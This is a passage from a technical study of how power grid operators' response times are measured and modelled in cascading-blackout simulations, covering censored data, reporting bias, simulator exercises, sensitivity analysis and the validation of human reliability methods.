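| Data centres, 2024 | During 82 seconds of faults | Unknown | Voltage brought back to normal | No collapse | Exact times of operators' actions |

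### Putting the records on one clock

A researcher has to put records from different control rooms and devices on the same clock before fitting the delay distributions described earlier. One method is to find an event that appears in every record, such as the drop in frequency when a large plant disconnects, and shift the records so that it occurs at the same time in all of them. The researcher should keep any remaining timing error in the data as a range.

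WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the Iberian investigators' admission that inaccurate clocks made the exact sequence of events hard to establish, and that some plant owners had no fault recordings at all. Rouco puts the Granada disconnection at 12:32:57.140, while a relay recording from Red Eléctrica begins about a tenth of a second later, at 12:32:57.237. The recorder may have started slightly after the disconnection. But some of the next disconnections were only 27 to 80 milliseconds apart, so a clock error of a tenth of a second could reverse their order.

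The times of operators' actions need less precision, but people often log them only to the minute. If they round down, an alarm logged at 12:16 and an action logged at 12:19 could be between just over two and just under four minutes apart. This uncertainty matters much more for a two-minute response than for a half-hour one. Telephone recordings are better evidence, especially of when operators recognised a problem. EPRI had recordings of calls between Spanish control rooms for its review.

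### Responses that the collapse cut off

If the grid collapses after 11 minutes, before the operator has finished responding, the response time is unknown but longer than 11 minutes. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving it out makes operators look faster than they are, because slow responses are the most likely to be cut off. Recording it as a response of 11 minutes has the same effect.

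Take ten invented incidents that all require the same task. Operators finished after 4, 7, 9, 12, 18 and 25 minutes. In the other four the grid collapsed first, after 1.5, 8, 11 and 20 minutes. The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool of survival analysis, estimates the chance that a response is still unfinished at each time. Whenever an operator finishes, it multiplies the previous estimate by the share of the remaining operators who are still working:

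| Minute | Operators still working just before | Share who continue | Chance that a response takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 7 | 8 | 7/8 | 78% |
| 9 | 6 | 5/6 | 65% |
| 12 | 4 | 3/4 | 49% |
| 18 | 3 | 2/3 | 32% |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The estimate counts the operator whose grid collapsed after 8 minutes as still working at minute 7 and leaves that operator out at minute 9. By this estimate, 49% of responses take longer than 15 minutes. Leaving out all four collapses would give 33%, and treating them as completed responses would give 30%. The 49% is very uncertain because it is based on only ten incidents, with an approximate 95% range of 12% to 85%. The estimate falls to 0% at 25 minutes only because the longest observed response ended then.

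To fit a lognormal or another distribution, a researcher chooses the parameters that make the whole set of observations most likely:

L = Π f(tᵢ) × Π [1 − F(cⱼ)]

Here f is the probability density of the response time and F its cumulative distribution. The tᵢ are the completed response times, and the cⱼ are the times at which a collapse cut off the others. A time known only to lie between a and b contributes F(b) − F(a). Fitting a lognormal distribution to the ten incidents gives these results:

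| Data used | Median | σ | Longer than 15 minutes | Longer than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six completed responses | 10.5 minutes | 0.60 | 28% | 4% |
| All ten incidents | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 | 43% | 11% |

Leaving out the collapses changes the median by less than three minutes but removes almost two-thirds of the responses that take more than half an hour.

The collapse at 1.5 minutes does not affect the Kaplan-Meier estimate, because it came before any operator had finished. Similarly, the last 84 seconds in Iberia show that the window was short but give almost no information about how fast the operators were. The 11 minutes from 12:22 are more informative.

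The method also assumes that the timing of a collapse is unrelated to how long the operators would have taken to respond. Real cascades probably break this assumption, since a severe failure can both leave operators less time to act and slow them down with a flood of alarms. The true response times would then be longer than the estimate. A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing incidents of similar severity, if there are enough of them.

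The automatic pause in the Flash Crash also cuts off the observation, which can be treated as censored at 14:45:28. Pooling traders with grid operators would make little sense, though, because their tasks have almost nothing in common. The real incidents in the earlier table are too varied to form one distribution for the same reason.

### Successes that nobody reports

Official reports describe disasters, so they leave out most occasions on which operators acted in time. Suppose 1,000 lines become overloaded, each with a 15-minute window, and the illustrative operator is late for 25% of them. If all 250 failures lead to reports but only 2% of the 750 successes do, the reports will contain 250 failures and 15 successes. A researcher who relied on them would conclude that operators are late 94% of the time.

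Censoring methods can't correct this, because the missing successes aren't in the data. If the researcher knew that only 2% of successes had led to a report, they could count each reported success 50 times and recover the 750. But that percentage is hard to find. If it were 4%, the same 15 reports would represent only 375 successes, and the estimated share of late responses would rise from 25% to 40%.

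Control room logs are a better source because they include ordinary days. Rouco shows that voltage in Spain also varied by tens of kilovolts within a few minutes on 22 and 24 April 2025, but neither episode ended in a blackout. Most people outside the industry would probably not have heard of either if the grid had not collapsed on 28 April.

Classification rules can also leave near misses unrecorded. Under the European incident scale, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain it lasted 16 seconds, so it did not qualify, and investigators classified the event by the blackout that followed. If the operators had managed to stop the cascade at that point, the high voltage alone would not have been recorded on the scale.

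The panel recommended that grid companies check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, according to POWER Magazine. If those checks also recorded when operators noticed the disconnection and what they did, researchers would have many ordinary responses to compare with those during disasters.

### Hindsight about the first sign

An investigator who knows how an incident ended can search backwards for the earliest warning, but the operators saw that warning among many others that led to nothing. Red Eléctrica maintains that no signs at 12:00 could have predicted the blackout, while EPRI describes the large, fast voltage changes earlier that morning as a precursor of instability. Counting from those changes makes the operators' apparent response time at least an hour longer.

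A fairer approach is to define the first sign by a rule that operators could have applied in advance, then apply that rule to ordinary days as well. Rouco's measure of how fast voltage changes picks out 22, 24 and 28 April, so an alarm based on it would have sounded on all three days, but only 28 April ended in a blackout. He developed the measure after the blackout, so it would need testing on other months and other grids. If the alarm sounded every week, operators might reasonably learn to treat it as routine, and it would be a poor point from which to measure their response time.

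Hindsight affects the choice of remedy too. Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW would have saved the grid in 2003, but an operator in Ohio would have had to cut off customers on purpose, with no working alarms and no certainty that a blackout was coming. Anyone would need time to justify such a decision, and counting every minute without action as delay ignores that part of the response time.

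### What simulator records add

Training simulators solve several of these problems. The instructor knows exactly when the fault began, every device uses the same clock, and the record includes crews that succeeded. Several crews can face the same fault, as the fourteen nuclear crews at Halden did, so differences between them aren't due to different accidents. A researcher can also pause the exercise to ask the operators what they think is happening, although the interruption may change what they do next.

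Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them quicker to notice it. Their exercises also end on schedule, so a crew that hasn't finished by then is another censored observation. Few exercises would run long enough to reproduce the delay in the Ohio control room, where almost an hour and a half passed between the alarm software failing and the call to the computer staff.

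Simulators may therefore estimate the variation between crews better than they estimate the typical delay in a real emergency. A modeller could take σ from simulator records and estimate the median from control room logs, including cases where the system collapsed before operators responded. This works only if surprise slows all crews by about the same factor. If it barely affects some crews and paralyses others, real response times will vary more than simulator times.

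Grid operators in Europe have no common requirement for simulator training or certification, according to EPRI, so records from different countries may not be comparable. The panel has recommended regular joint drills to test how quickly grid companies and power producers respond. These drills could also time the telephone calls between companies, which exercises in a single control room leave out.

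## How much do the results change with the assumed response time?

Incident records and simulator exercises support a wide range of plausible response times for the same task. The effect of choosing one time over another depends on how the damage grows while the operator is still working. In some simulations most of the damage occurs early, so the first few minutes of delay add the most. In others, each minute of delay adds as much damage as the one before, or more. Few researchers have tested how the assumed response time changes the results, and Yao and colleagues note that work on cascades seldom studies the operator's delay.

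### From 15 minutes to 30 on a heavily loaded grid

Schläpfer and colleagues varied how long operators take to find a solution to an overload on the 73-bus Reliability Test System. They set demand and power plant capacity to 1.37 times normal, the highest level at which the lines can carry the load when no equipment has randomly failed.

When the operator's delay increased from 15 to 30 minutes, the energy not supplied because the grid had split into separate pieces rose by about 26%. An operator who acted only after five hours still reduced this loss by about 30% compared with having no operator. If extra delay never helps, the 30-minute operator therefore leaves at most about 70% of the loss without an operator, and the 15-minute operator at most about 56%.

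Losses from a shortage of generation also grew with the delay, because a grid that splits more often has fewer spare generators in each piece. The customers whom operators deliberately disconnected were a negligible share of the total.

### Why five hours is not too late in this model

Lines in this model disconnect at a random flow threshold and do not heat up, so a line that stays connected when an overload begins can carry it until the flow rises. An operator who responds five hours later can therefore still prevent a failure that the next rise in demand would have caused.

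A real conductor gets hotter in the meantime. Schläpfer and Mancarella (2014), in *Probabilistic Modeling and Simulation of Transmission Line Temperatures under Fluctuating Power Flows*, follow its temperature T with

c dT/dt = I²R + P_S − P_C − P_R

where c is the conductor's heat capacity and the right side is the heat balance given at the beginning, which is zero once the temperature stops changing. They put the typical length of such a temperature change at about 30 minutes. An overloaded line should therefore reach a dangerous temperature within roughly that time or not at all. *Controlled Tripping of Overheated Lines Mitigates Power Outages* (2011) gives operators even less time. When several lines overheat, it expects one of them to disconnect within a few minutes unless somebody acts.

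The heating formula in *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* gives a rough idea of how this would affect the 73-bus result. In the earlier example, an operator who acts after 15 minutes can save the line if the overload is below about 20%. If the operator takes 30 minutes, the overload must be below about 6%. The line can carry a 1% overload for about 55 minutes, so an operator who takes five hours is too late even for that.

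Including heating would probably remove most of the 30% benefit at five hours. The effect on the 26% figure is harder to predict. More lines would fail between minutes 15 and 30, which would widen the gap between the two operators, but neither operator could handle the largest overloads.

### Switzerland with and without an operator

Schläpfer and colleagues also modelled the Swiss high-voltage grid, with 161 buses and 229 lines. They compared an operator who takes 15 minutes to respond with no operator. The operator prevented a high fraction of the blackouts larger than 200 MW, which is about 2% of the country's peak demand, and made less difference to smaller ones. A large blackout usually requires a series of line failures, so the operator has several chances to interrupt it, but a single failure can cause a small blackout before anyone can act.

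This pattern is more useful than the reverse would be, because large blackouts have historically carried more total risk than medium ones. But the comparison includes only one delay, so it estimates how much an operator helps on this grid, not how much more a faster operator would help.

### Why the first minutes can matter most

Yao and colleagues varied the redispatch delay on a much smaller grid, with four nodes and five lines. One line fails at the start, and the simulation follows the grid for the next hour. Risk rose as the delay increased, most steeply when the delay was short.

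A simple calculation suggests why. If a line fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it fails before an operator acts at time d is

P(d) = 1 − e^(−λd)

If λ is 0.05 per minute, the first five minutes of delay raise the chance of failure by 22 percentage points, but the five minutes between 25 and 30 raise it by only 6, because the line has probably failed by then.

Yao and colleagues say redispatch usually starts 5 to 10 minutes after an event, so they expect a shorter delay to reduce risk effectively. They suggest using a curve of risk against delay to decide whether a faster control system is worth its cost. But a five-line grid can't show where the steep part of that curve ends on a real network, so a grid company would have to repeat the test on its own system.

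They also varied the interval in which the simulation allows at most one slow failure. Risk changed little as this interval went from 3 to 20 minutes. It fell slightly at the longer settings because fewer slow failures can then occur in an hour. The interval exists only in the simulation, so if risk had depended heavily on it, part of the apparent effect of delay could have come from how the program divides time.

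### A network where every minute costs the same

*The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution Systems* reports results for seven mean response times, from zero to an hour. Its test network has 13 branches and 42 customers. When a branch fails, the operator decides how to isolate it and reconnect the healthy branches beyond it, and automatic switches carry out the decision at once. The response time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. The researchers simulated 1,000 years for each mean response time and repeated this 1,000 times.

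| Mean delay | Hours without power per customer per year | Change from no delay | Interruptions per customer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.953 | – | 0.318 |
| 1 minute | 0.956 | +0.3% | 0.336 |
| 5 minutes | 0.969 | +1.6% | 0.336 |
| 10 minutes | 0.984 | +3.2% | 0.336 |
| 20 minutes | 1.014 | +6.4% | 0.336 |
| 40 minutes | 1.075 | +12.8% | 0.336 |
| 60 minutes | 1.136 | +19.2% | 0.336 |

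(The paper gives smaller percentages for 5 and 10 minutes because it compares each of them with the row above instead of with zero.)

Each extra minute of average delay adds about 11 seconds a year to a customer's time without power. The number of interruptions rises by almost 6% with any delay, because customers on healthy branches lose power while the operator decides. It then stays the same whether the decision takes a minute or an hour, so counting only interruptions would miss the effect of a slower operator. The number of system failures similarly rises by almost 4% with any delay and does not rise further.

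The scale can also make an effect look smaller. The paper expresses availability as a "number of nines", a logarithmic measure in which 99.9% counts as 3. An hour's delay lowers this number by only 1.6%, from 3.20 to 3.15, but it increases the time during which at least one customer has no power by 13%, from about 5.5 to 6.2 hours a year.

On this network, adding communication failures raised the time without power from 0.457 to 0.953 hours a year, nearly three times the increase from the operators' one-hour delay. The straight-line relationship depends on failures occurring far apart in time. The researchers expect a chain effect in larger systems, where another failure may happen while the operators are still dealing with the first.

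### When failures multiply

A small growth model shows how strong such a chain effect could be. Wang and colleagues note that the number of failures in a cascade grows exponentially with time. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows at a rate g of 0.1 a minute until the operator acts at time d and stops it:

N(d) = N₀ e^(gd)

where N₀ is the number of initial failures. A delay of 5 minutes multiplies the failures by 1.6, a delay of 15 minutes by 4.5, and a delay of 30 minutes by 20. Going from 15 to 30 minutes therefore makes the cascade 4.5 times larger, whereas the same change on the 73-bus grid increased one type of loss by 26%.

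Now let the delay vary from one cascade to the next, following an exponential distribution with mean m. The average multiple is

E[N]/N₀ = ∫₀^∞ e^(gt) (1/m) e^(−t/m) dt = 1/(1 − gm)

With g at 0.1, this becomes 1/(1 − 0.1m). The multiple is 2 for a mean delay of 5 minutes and 10 for a mean of 9 minutes. For a mean of 10 minutes or more, the average is infinite, because the damage from longer delays grows at least as fast as their probability shrinks.

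A real network runs out of lines to lose. The 118-bus test network has 186, so a cascade that starts with two failures can multiply them by 93 at most. That cap gives these results:

| Mean delay | Every response takes the mean | Exponential delay, no cap | Exponential delay, capped at 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 | No limit | 5.5 |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 | No limit | 12 |
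| 30 minutes | 20 | No limit | 30 |
| 60 minutes | 93 (capped) | No limit | 52 |

When the mean response time is 15 minutes, variation in the delay more than doubles the average size of a cascade. When the mean is 60 minutes, variation makes the average cascade smaller, because an operator who always takes an hour acts after every line has failed, while one whose delay varies sometimes acts early enough to save most of the lines.

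The illustrative operator from the earlier sections, whose delay is lognormal with a median of 10 minutes and σ = 0.6, takes 12 minutes on average to respond. With the same cap, cascades under this operator grow 5.2-fold on average, compared with 3.3-fold if every response took exactly 12 minutes. The slowest 5% of responses account for more than a third of the failures. Reducing σ to 0.28 would lower the average growth to 3.0-fold, about the same improvement as cutting the median from 10 minutes to 7. A control room could gain as much by preventing very slow responses as by speeding up all of them.

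The effect of variation in response time depends on how damage grows with delay. On the distribution network, where each minute of delay adds the same damage, only the average delay affects the expected loss. Variation around the same average reduces the expected loss if damage levels off, as in the calculation for a single line, and increases it if damage accelerates. Using one fixed delay can therefore underestimate or overestimate the loss, even if the average is correct.

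The growth model is much cruder than a grid simulation. It keeps g constant, although real cascades often develop slowly at first and then very fast. The result depends on g as strongly as on the delay, so measuring response times more precisely helps little if the growth rate is unknown. At a 15-minute delay, halving g lowers the multiple from 4.5 to 2.1, and doubling it raises the multiple to 20.

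### When the delay hardly matters

If the operator has one chance to act, the expected loss is

L = L₀ − qF(w)(L₀ − L₁)

L₀ is the loss without any action, L₁ the loss after a timely action that works, q the chance that a timely action works, and F(w) the chance that the operator finishes within the window w. The response time affects only F(w).

If the fast phase starts before any operator could respond, F(w), the chance of acting in time, stays near zero, and the blackout is nearly the same for any plausible delay. For example, with a window of 1.5 minutes, halving the illustrative operator's median response time from 10 minutes to 5 raises that chance from less than 0.1% to about 2%.

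The delay also matters less if the action seldom works. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* gives a loss of 974 MW if the operator does nothing and 73 MW after the best correction. With these losses, extending the window from 15 to 30 minutes reduces the expected loss by about 195 MW if a timely action always works, but by only 39 MW if it works one time in five.

Operators can also take what Kamyab and colleagues call counter-productive actions. L₁ is then larger than L₀, so a shorter delay increases the expected loss.

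On a lightly loaded grid, L₀ and L₁ are both small because one failure rarely overloads anything else. Schläpfer and colleagues simulated the 73-bus grid without an operator at four levels of demand. At the normal level and 10% above it, the frequency of blackouts fell roughly exponentially with their size. At 20% above normal, large blackouts became markedly more common, and at 37% above normal there were many of between 10,000 and 100,000 megawatt-hours. They varied the operator's delay only at this highest level, so 26% is probably near the upper end of what their model would give.

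Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on the 118-bus network. Once demand is below about half of generating capacity, reducing it further hardly changes the chance that a cascade stops.

### Varying the delay together with other assumptions

Because the effect of delay depends on load, on how lines disconnect and on whether the operator's decision is right, a test that changes only the delay can miss it. In this invented example, each setting is equally likely:

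| | 5-minute delay | 30-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low load | 0 MW lost | 0 MW lost |
| High load | 100 MW lost | 500 MW lost |

Delay has no effect at low load but increases the loss fivefold at high load, so results from only one of these loads don't describe the whole table.

Sobol's method deals with this by varying all the inputs at once and dividing the variance of the result among them. An input's main effect is

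S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the result, here the megawatts lost, and X_i is the input. The numerator measures how much the average result changes when X_i changes and everything else varies freely. In the example, load alone explains 53% of the variance and delay alone explains 24%. The remaining 24% comes from their interaction, the extra loss when high load and a long delay occur together. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The total effect of delay, including the interaction, is 47%, so a modeller shouldn't fix the delay just because its main effect looks modest.

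The ranking of inputs can also change with the type of event. *Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (2024) applies Sobol's method to a model of how customers' equipment behaves during grid faults. Most parameters had a consistent influence across three types of fault, but when one type of motor stalled, a single parameter became far more influential than all the others. In a cascade study, response time could similarly have little influence on most runs but a very large influence on those with a long slow phase. Calculating the Sobol indices separately for each type of cascade would show whether this happens.

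A grid study should vary at least the load level, the rule by which lines disconnect, the median and σ of the response time, and the chance of a correct decision. For the disconnection rule, it should test a different mechanism, such as line heating instead of a random threshold, as well as different values of the same threshold. Kamyab and colleagues have already tested different probabilities of operator failure, which is one measure of decision quality.

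The results also depend on the failure rates assumed for particular lines. In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014), halving the failure probabilities of three lines in a model of the Polish grid reduced the total cascade risk by 33%. Shortening the assumed response time from 30 minutes to 15 on the 73-bus grid would reduce the loss from splitting by about 21%. The grids and measures differ, but errors in the failure rates of a few lines could matter as much as the operator's speed.

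### Keeping the number of runs manageable

Testing every combination of five inputs at three values each requires 243 runs. Schläpfer and colleagues needed 50 hours to simulate about 1,000 years on one computer. At that rate, the 243 runs would take almost 17 months, though a modeller can reduce this in several ways.

One is to give every version of the operator the same random equipment failures. The difference between two versions then comes mostly from the operators and much less from luck:

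Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 100 MW with each of the two operators. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 141 MW. If using the same failures for both operators gives the losses a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 45 MW, and the modeller needs only a tenth as many runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

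Another way is to reuse old runs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk*, derive a method for recalculating blackout risk when components' failure probabilities change, using a set of cascades that the modeller has already simulated. A modeller could treat response times similarly by weighting each old run by

weight = f_new(t) / f_old(t)

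where t is the response time in that run, and f_old and f_new are the old and new probability densities. If the median falls from 10 minutes to 8 and σ stays at 0.6, a run with a 20-minute response counts as 0.61 of a run, and one with a 5-minute response counts as 1.43. The method needs old runs that cover the new range of times. Runs with a fixed 10-minute delay contain no information about what happens at 20.

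### Why a ranking may survive when the absolute risk does not

Absolute risk depends on failure probabilities that nobody knows well. Yao and colleagues point out that whether a line sags into a tree, just one cause of failure, depends on the current, the conductor, the wind, the sun and the height of the vegetation. They describe existing models of such failures as intuitive but not accurate enough. Schläpfer and colleagues do not claim to measure the absolute reliability of the Swiss grid.

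Comparing two policies can be more reliable than estimating the expected loss under either one, because some errors affect both equally. If a model overestimates the probability of every cascade by a factor of two, it doubles the expected loss under each policy, and their ranking stays the same. But errors in the time available to operators often affect one policy more than the other, which can change the ranking.

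Suppose the illustrative operator makes the right decision 80% of the time. A grid company can pay for faster alarms, which cut the median response time from 10 minutes to 7, or for training, which raises the share of right decisions to 90%.

| | Success with a 15-minute window | Success with a 30-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 77% |
| Faster alarms | 72% | 79% |
| Better decisions | 68% | 87% |

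Faster alarms are better than training if an overloaded line lasts 15 minutes, but worse if it lasts 30. Doubling the size of every blackout would not change either ranking. For comparing the two policies, a good estimate of how long overloaded lines last is therefore more important than an accurate blackout frequency.

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) includes a useful way to make such comparisons. It measures the effect of each redispatch against doing nothing from the same grid state:

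Δρ = ρ_redispatch − ρ_nothing

where ρ is the loading of the most heavily loaded line. When it ranks pairs of actions, it leaves out those with nearly equal effects, so that tiny differences don't count as preferences. A study of response times could do the same with whole policies. It would run both policies on the same cascades under each combination of assumptions, then report how often each one wins and how often they nearly tie. A policy that wins under 95% of the combinations is a fairly safe choice even if the predicted megawatts are wrong. If it wins under only 55%, the modeller should find out which assumption reverses the order.

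## How can the human part of a simulation be tested?

A simulation can rank two policies the same way under every assumption tested and still be wrong about people, because every run uses the same model of the operator. In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio and other members of an IEEE working group separate verification, which checks that a program gives the answers its own assumptions imply, from validation, which checks whether those answers are right. When validating an operator model, it helps to check separately whether its parameters are plausible and whether its predictions are accurate.

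### Code, parameters and predictions

A modeller can check the code without involving real operators. The illustrative operator (median 10 minutes, σ = 0.6) should miss a fixed 15-minute window in 25% of runs. A delay of zero should reproduce the result for instant redispatch, and an infinite delay should reproduce the result without an operator. These checks take little effort and can catch software bugs like the one that affected Sabot and colleagues' timings.

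Code that works perfectly can still contain implausible parameter values, so each value needs supporting evidence. Idaho National Laboratory describes earlier studies that drew operators' response times from a lognormal distribution. Task complexity set one parameter at 5, 15 or 45 minutes, and stress set the other at 5, 15 or 30 minutes. If these are the mean and the standard deviation, the median response time for a simple task is about 3.5 minutes under normal stress and 49 seconds under extreme stress. Extreme stress would then make the typical operator about four times faster, because a wider lognormal distribution with the same mean has more very short times as well as more very long ones.

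Testing whether a model predicts accurately requires observations that were not used to choose its parameters. HUNTER's close match to the complex tube rupture does not meet this requirement, because its multiplier came from the same crews' times.

### Blind predictions for fourteen crews

Nuclear researchers have run the most thorough tests of this kind. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) compared predictions from human reliability methods with the performance of fourteen licensed crews in the Halden simulator. Each crew handled a base and a complex version of each of two accidents, a tube rupture and a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions for fifteen possible failures, such as not isolating the leaking steam generator in time.

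The organisers limited what each group knew. The crews didn't know in advance which accidents they would face, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw how the crews had done.

The methods gave widely different error probabilities for the same task, even though every team had the same detailed description. Some gave probabilities that were too low for the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method's estimates were consistently high or low. The NRC concludes that analysts can't rely on any of the methods to give a cautious upper estimate, although regulators often assume that some do.

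The crews provide a much better test of predictions for hard tasks than for easy ones. Seven of the fourteen crews failed in the complex tube rupture, which puts the true failure probability between about 23% and 77%, so a prediction of 1% is clearly wrong. In the base version the study counted no failures, which at 95% confidence shows only that the probability is below about 19%. Predictions of 0.1% and 10% are both consistent with that. Confirming a probability below 0.1% would take about 3,000 crews without a failure.

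Some methods describe how a crew might fail instead of multiplying performance-shaping factors. Their descriptions often matched what crews did, but their error probabilities were not necessarily closer to the data. An analyst could predict that crews would become absorbed in a procedure and overlook the water level, but have no reliable way to estimate how likely that was.

The feedwater accident also contradicted the common assumption that a crew that fails one task is more likely to fail the next. Several crews did not start an emergency cooling method before the steam generators ran dry, but all of them started it later, before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had predicted too many failures at this second stage. A cascade simulation that makes every late operator less reliable from then on could contain the same error, because a worsening accident also gives operators clearer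 signs.

### When two teams use the same method

The Halden study could not separate the effect of the method from that of the people applying it, because nearly every team used a different method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at an American plant's training simulator. Two teams applied each of four methods, and a ninth team used a hybrid. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the instructors.

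Only four crews took part, across three simulated accidents. All four failed the task in a loss of cooling water. In a loss of feedwater followed by a tube rupture, three of the four failed one task and none failed another task. None of the three crews with usable data failed in an ordinary tube rupture.

Most methods ranked the tasks roughly correctly, though many teams underestimated the hardest. Two teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. That is closer agreement than the Halden results suggested, but a tenfold difference is still large for a cascade model. In Wang and colleagues' simulated grid, cutting the base error rate tenfold removed almost all the effect of human error. Their model uses SPAR-H, the method the American teams agreed on least when they applied it.

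Timing was one source of disagreement. Analysts had to decide which procedure steps to count and how much to allow for distractions, and Liao and colleagues warn that small differences in the time window can greatly change the error probability. Two careful analysts could easily choose windows that differ by five minutes. For an operator whose median response time is 10 minutes, with σ = 0.28, the chance of being late is 0.7% with a 20-minute window and 0.05% with a 25-minute window.

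### Two methods in one plant's risk model

Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, tested how much the choice of method affects the risk model of a whole plant, using the Swiss nuclear plant Gösgen-Däniken. They selected 25 operator actions. The original model used THERP for both diagnosis and execution. The second version used HCR/ORE for diagnosis, which fits a lognormal distribution to crews' response times, and kept THERP for execution.

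HCR/ORE adjusts the median response time for conditions:

T = T₀(1 + k₁)(1 + k₂)(1 + k₃)

T₀ is the nominal median time, and the three coefficients represent experience, stress and the quality of the displays. For one slow action, stress raised the median time by 28% and mediocre displays raised it by a further 44%, from 60 minutes to 110.6 in total, and the error probability rose from 0.45% to 5.3%. For a fast action with experienced operators and excellent displays, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 1.2 and the error probability fell from 1.4% to 0.34%.

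The plant's calculated core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core, fell by about 33%, although the average error probability across the 25 actions more than doubled, from 1.1% to 2.9%. The error probability rose for eleven actions, fell for twelve and stayed the same for two. The actions that became more reliable must therefore matter more in the plant's accident sequences. A simple average of an operator model's errors over many tasks could hide this, so a test should weight each task by its effect on the final risk.

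The 33% measures how much the two methods disagree, but it doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because no crews took part. According to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, the main difference between the Halden study and earlier benchmarks is that the Halden study compared methods with data instead of with each other. Like the older time-reliability curves, HCR/ORE in effect assumes that enough time guarantees the right diagnosis.

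### Checking cascades against history and each other

Grid researchers rarely have anything like the Halden data. Dai and colleagues note that complete blackout records are rare because companies keep them confidential or nobody collects them systematically, so few simulators can be compared with a particular cascade.

Even with good records, reproducing one cascade is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. Bialek and colleagues describe a reconstruction of the August 1996 blackout in western North America, which cut off 7.5 million customers. The researchers had to adjust their component models substantially before the simulation matched. Such adjustments can reveal faulty equipment data, but they don't show that the same settings will work for the next blackout. An exact match is also too strict a test, since one line that barely stays in service can change the rest of the cascade,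 and the real grid might behave differently on two similar days.

The working group therefore recommends comparing statistics as well, such as the distribution of blackout sizes and how far outages spread. A simulator fails this test if it never produces the very large blackouts found in real records, but the group states that a good statistical match does not prove a model valid.

Outage statistics can show that a model of the network is wrong. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) finds that real outages don't simply spread from one line to its neighbours, which rules out a class of abstract network models that assume they do. It also reports that researchers had done very little quantitative checking of cascade models against real data.

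Comparing simulators with each other avoids the shortage of records. *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018) compared several widely used steady-state methods on the 73-bus Reliability Test System, looking at expected lost demand, the distributions of lost demand and failed lines, and the lines each method identified as critical. The methods showed common trends but differed enough that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations. When Subramanyam and colleagues compared their simulator with another, the curves for the chance of exceeding each blackout size had similar shapes but started at different levels. Agreement between simulators is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistake, and most grid simulators assume that the operator never misjudges the situation.

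### Why blackout statistics can't identify the operator

OPA, whose operators redispatch instantly and perfectly, has reproduced historical statistics reasonably well. Bialek and colleagues report an early comparison on a 1,553-bus model of the western North American grid, and Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues repeated it on a much more detailed model in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. Subramanyam and colleagues' simulator, which has no operator, also produces the large blackouts and early acceleration of real cascades. A simulation can evidently match these patterns without modelling operators realistically.

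A small invented model shows the reason. An overloaded line fails at rate λ, and the operator completes a correction at rate r. A correction ends the cascade, while a failure overloads another line and starts both clocks again. The chance of another failure at each stage is

p = λ / (λ + r)

and the chance of at least n more failures is pⁿ. Doubling both rates leaves p unchanged. Counts of failed lines can therefore reveal the ratio of the two rates but neither rate by itself.

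| | Heavy load, fast operator | Light load, slow operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before an overloaded line fails | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average response time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of another failure at each stage | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of at least three more failures | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| The same chance if responses are 2 minutes faster on average | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Average time to the next failure or correction | 3.3 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

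Both grids have the same distribution of cascade sizes. But a new alarm display that saves two minutes prevents two-thirds of the larger cascades on the heavily loaded grid and only a fifth on the other. A company that calibrated its simulator to blackout sizes alone could not tell which benefit to expect.

Wang and colleagues' model has a similar ambiguity, since either error-prone operators or higher demand can make its very large blackouts more common.

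More years of blackout data would not solve this, and the data accumulate slowly. Bialek and colleagues report about 13 North American blackouts a year above roughly 300 MW. If these occurred independently, the yearly count would typically vary between 6 and 20 by chance alone. Carreras and colleagues also found that the average blackout size varies greatly from year to year.

In the last row of the table, events come four times as fast on the heavily loaded grid, so records with accurate times can distinguish the two cases. Knowing the load helps too, although a line's survival time also depends on wind and vegetation. Incident reports alone would still be misleading, because they leave out most of the cascades that operators stopped.

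### Predicting exercises nobody has seen

Training simulators allow a stronger test, because the instructor controls the load and records every action. The Halden study's blind protocol is a good model for it. A grid version could work like this:

1. The modeller fixes the operator model, including its parameters and the definition of a failure, and hands it to somebody else.
2. Instructors choose exercises that the modeller has not seen. Some should contain a new type of fault, since new crews facing a familiar fault are an easier test.
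3. For each exercise, the model predicts a distribution of response times and a probability for each possible action, including doing nothing and making matters worse.
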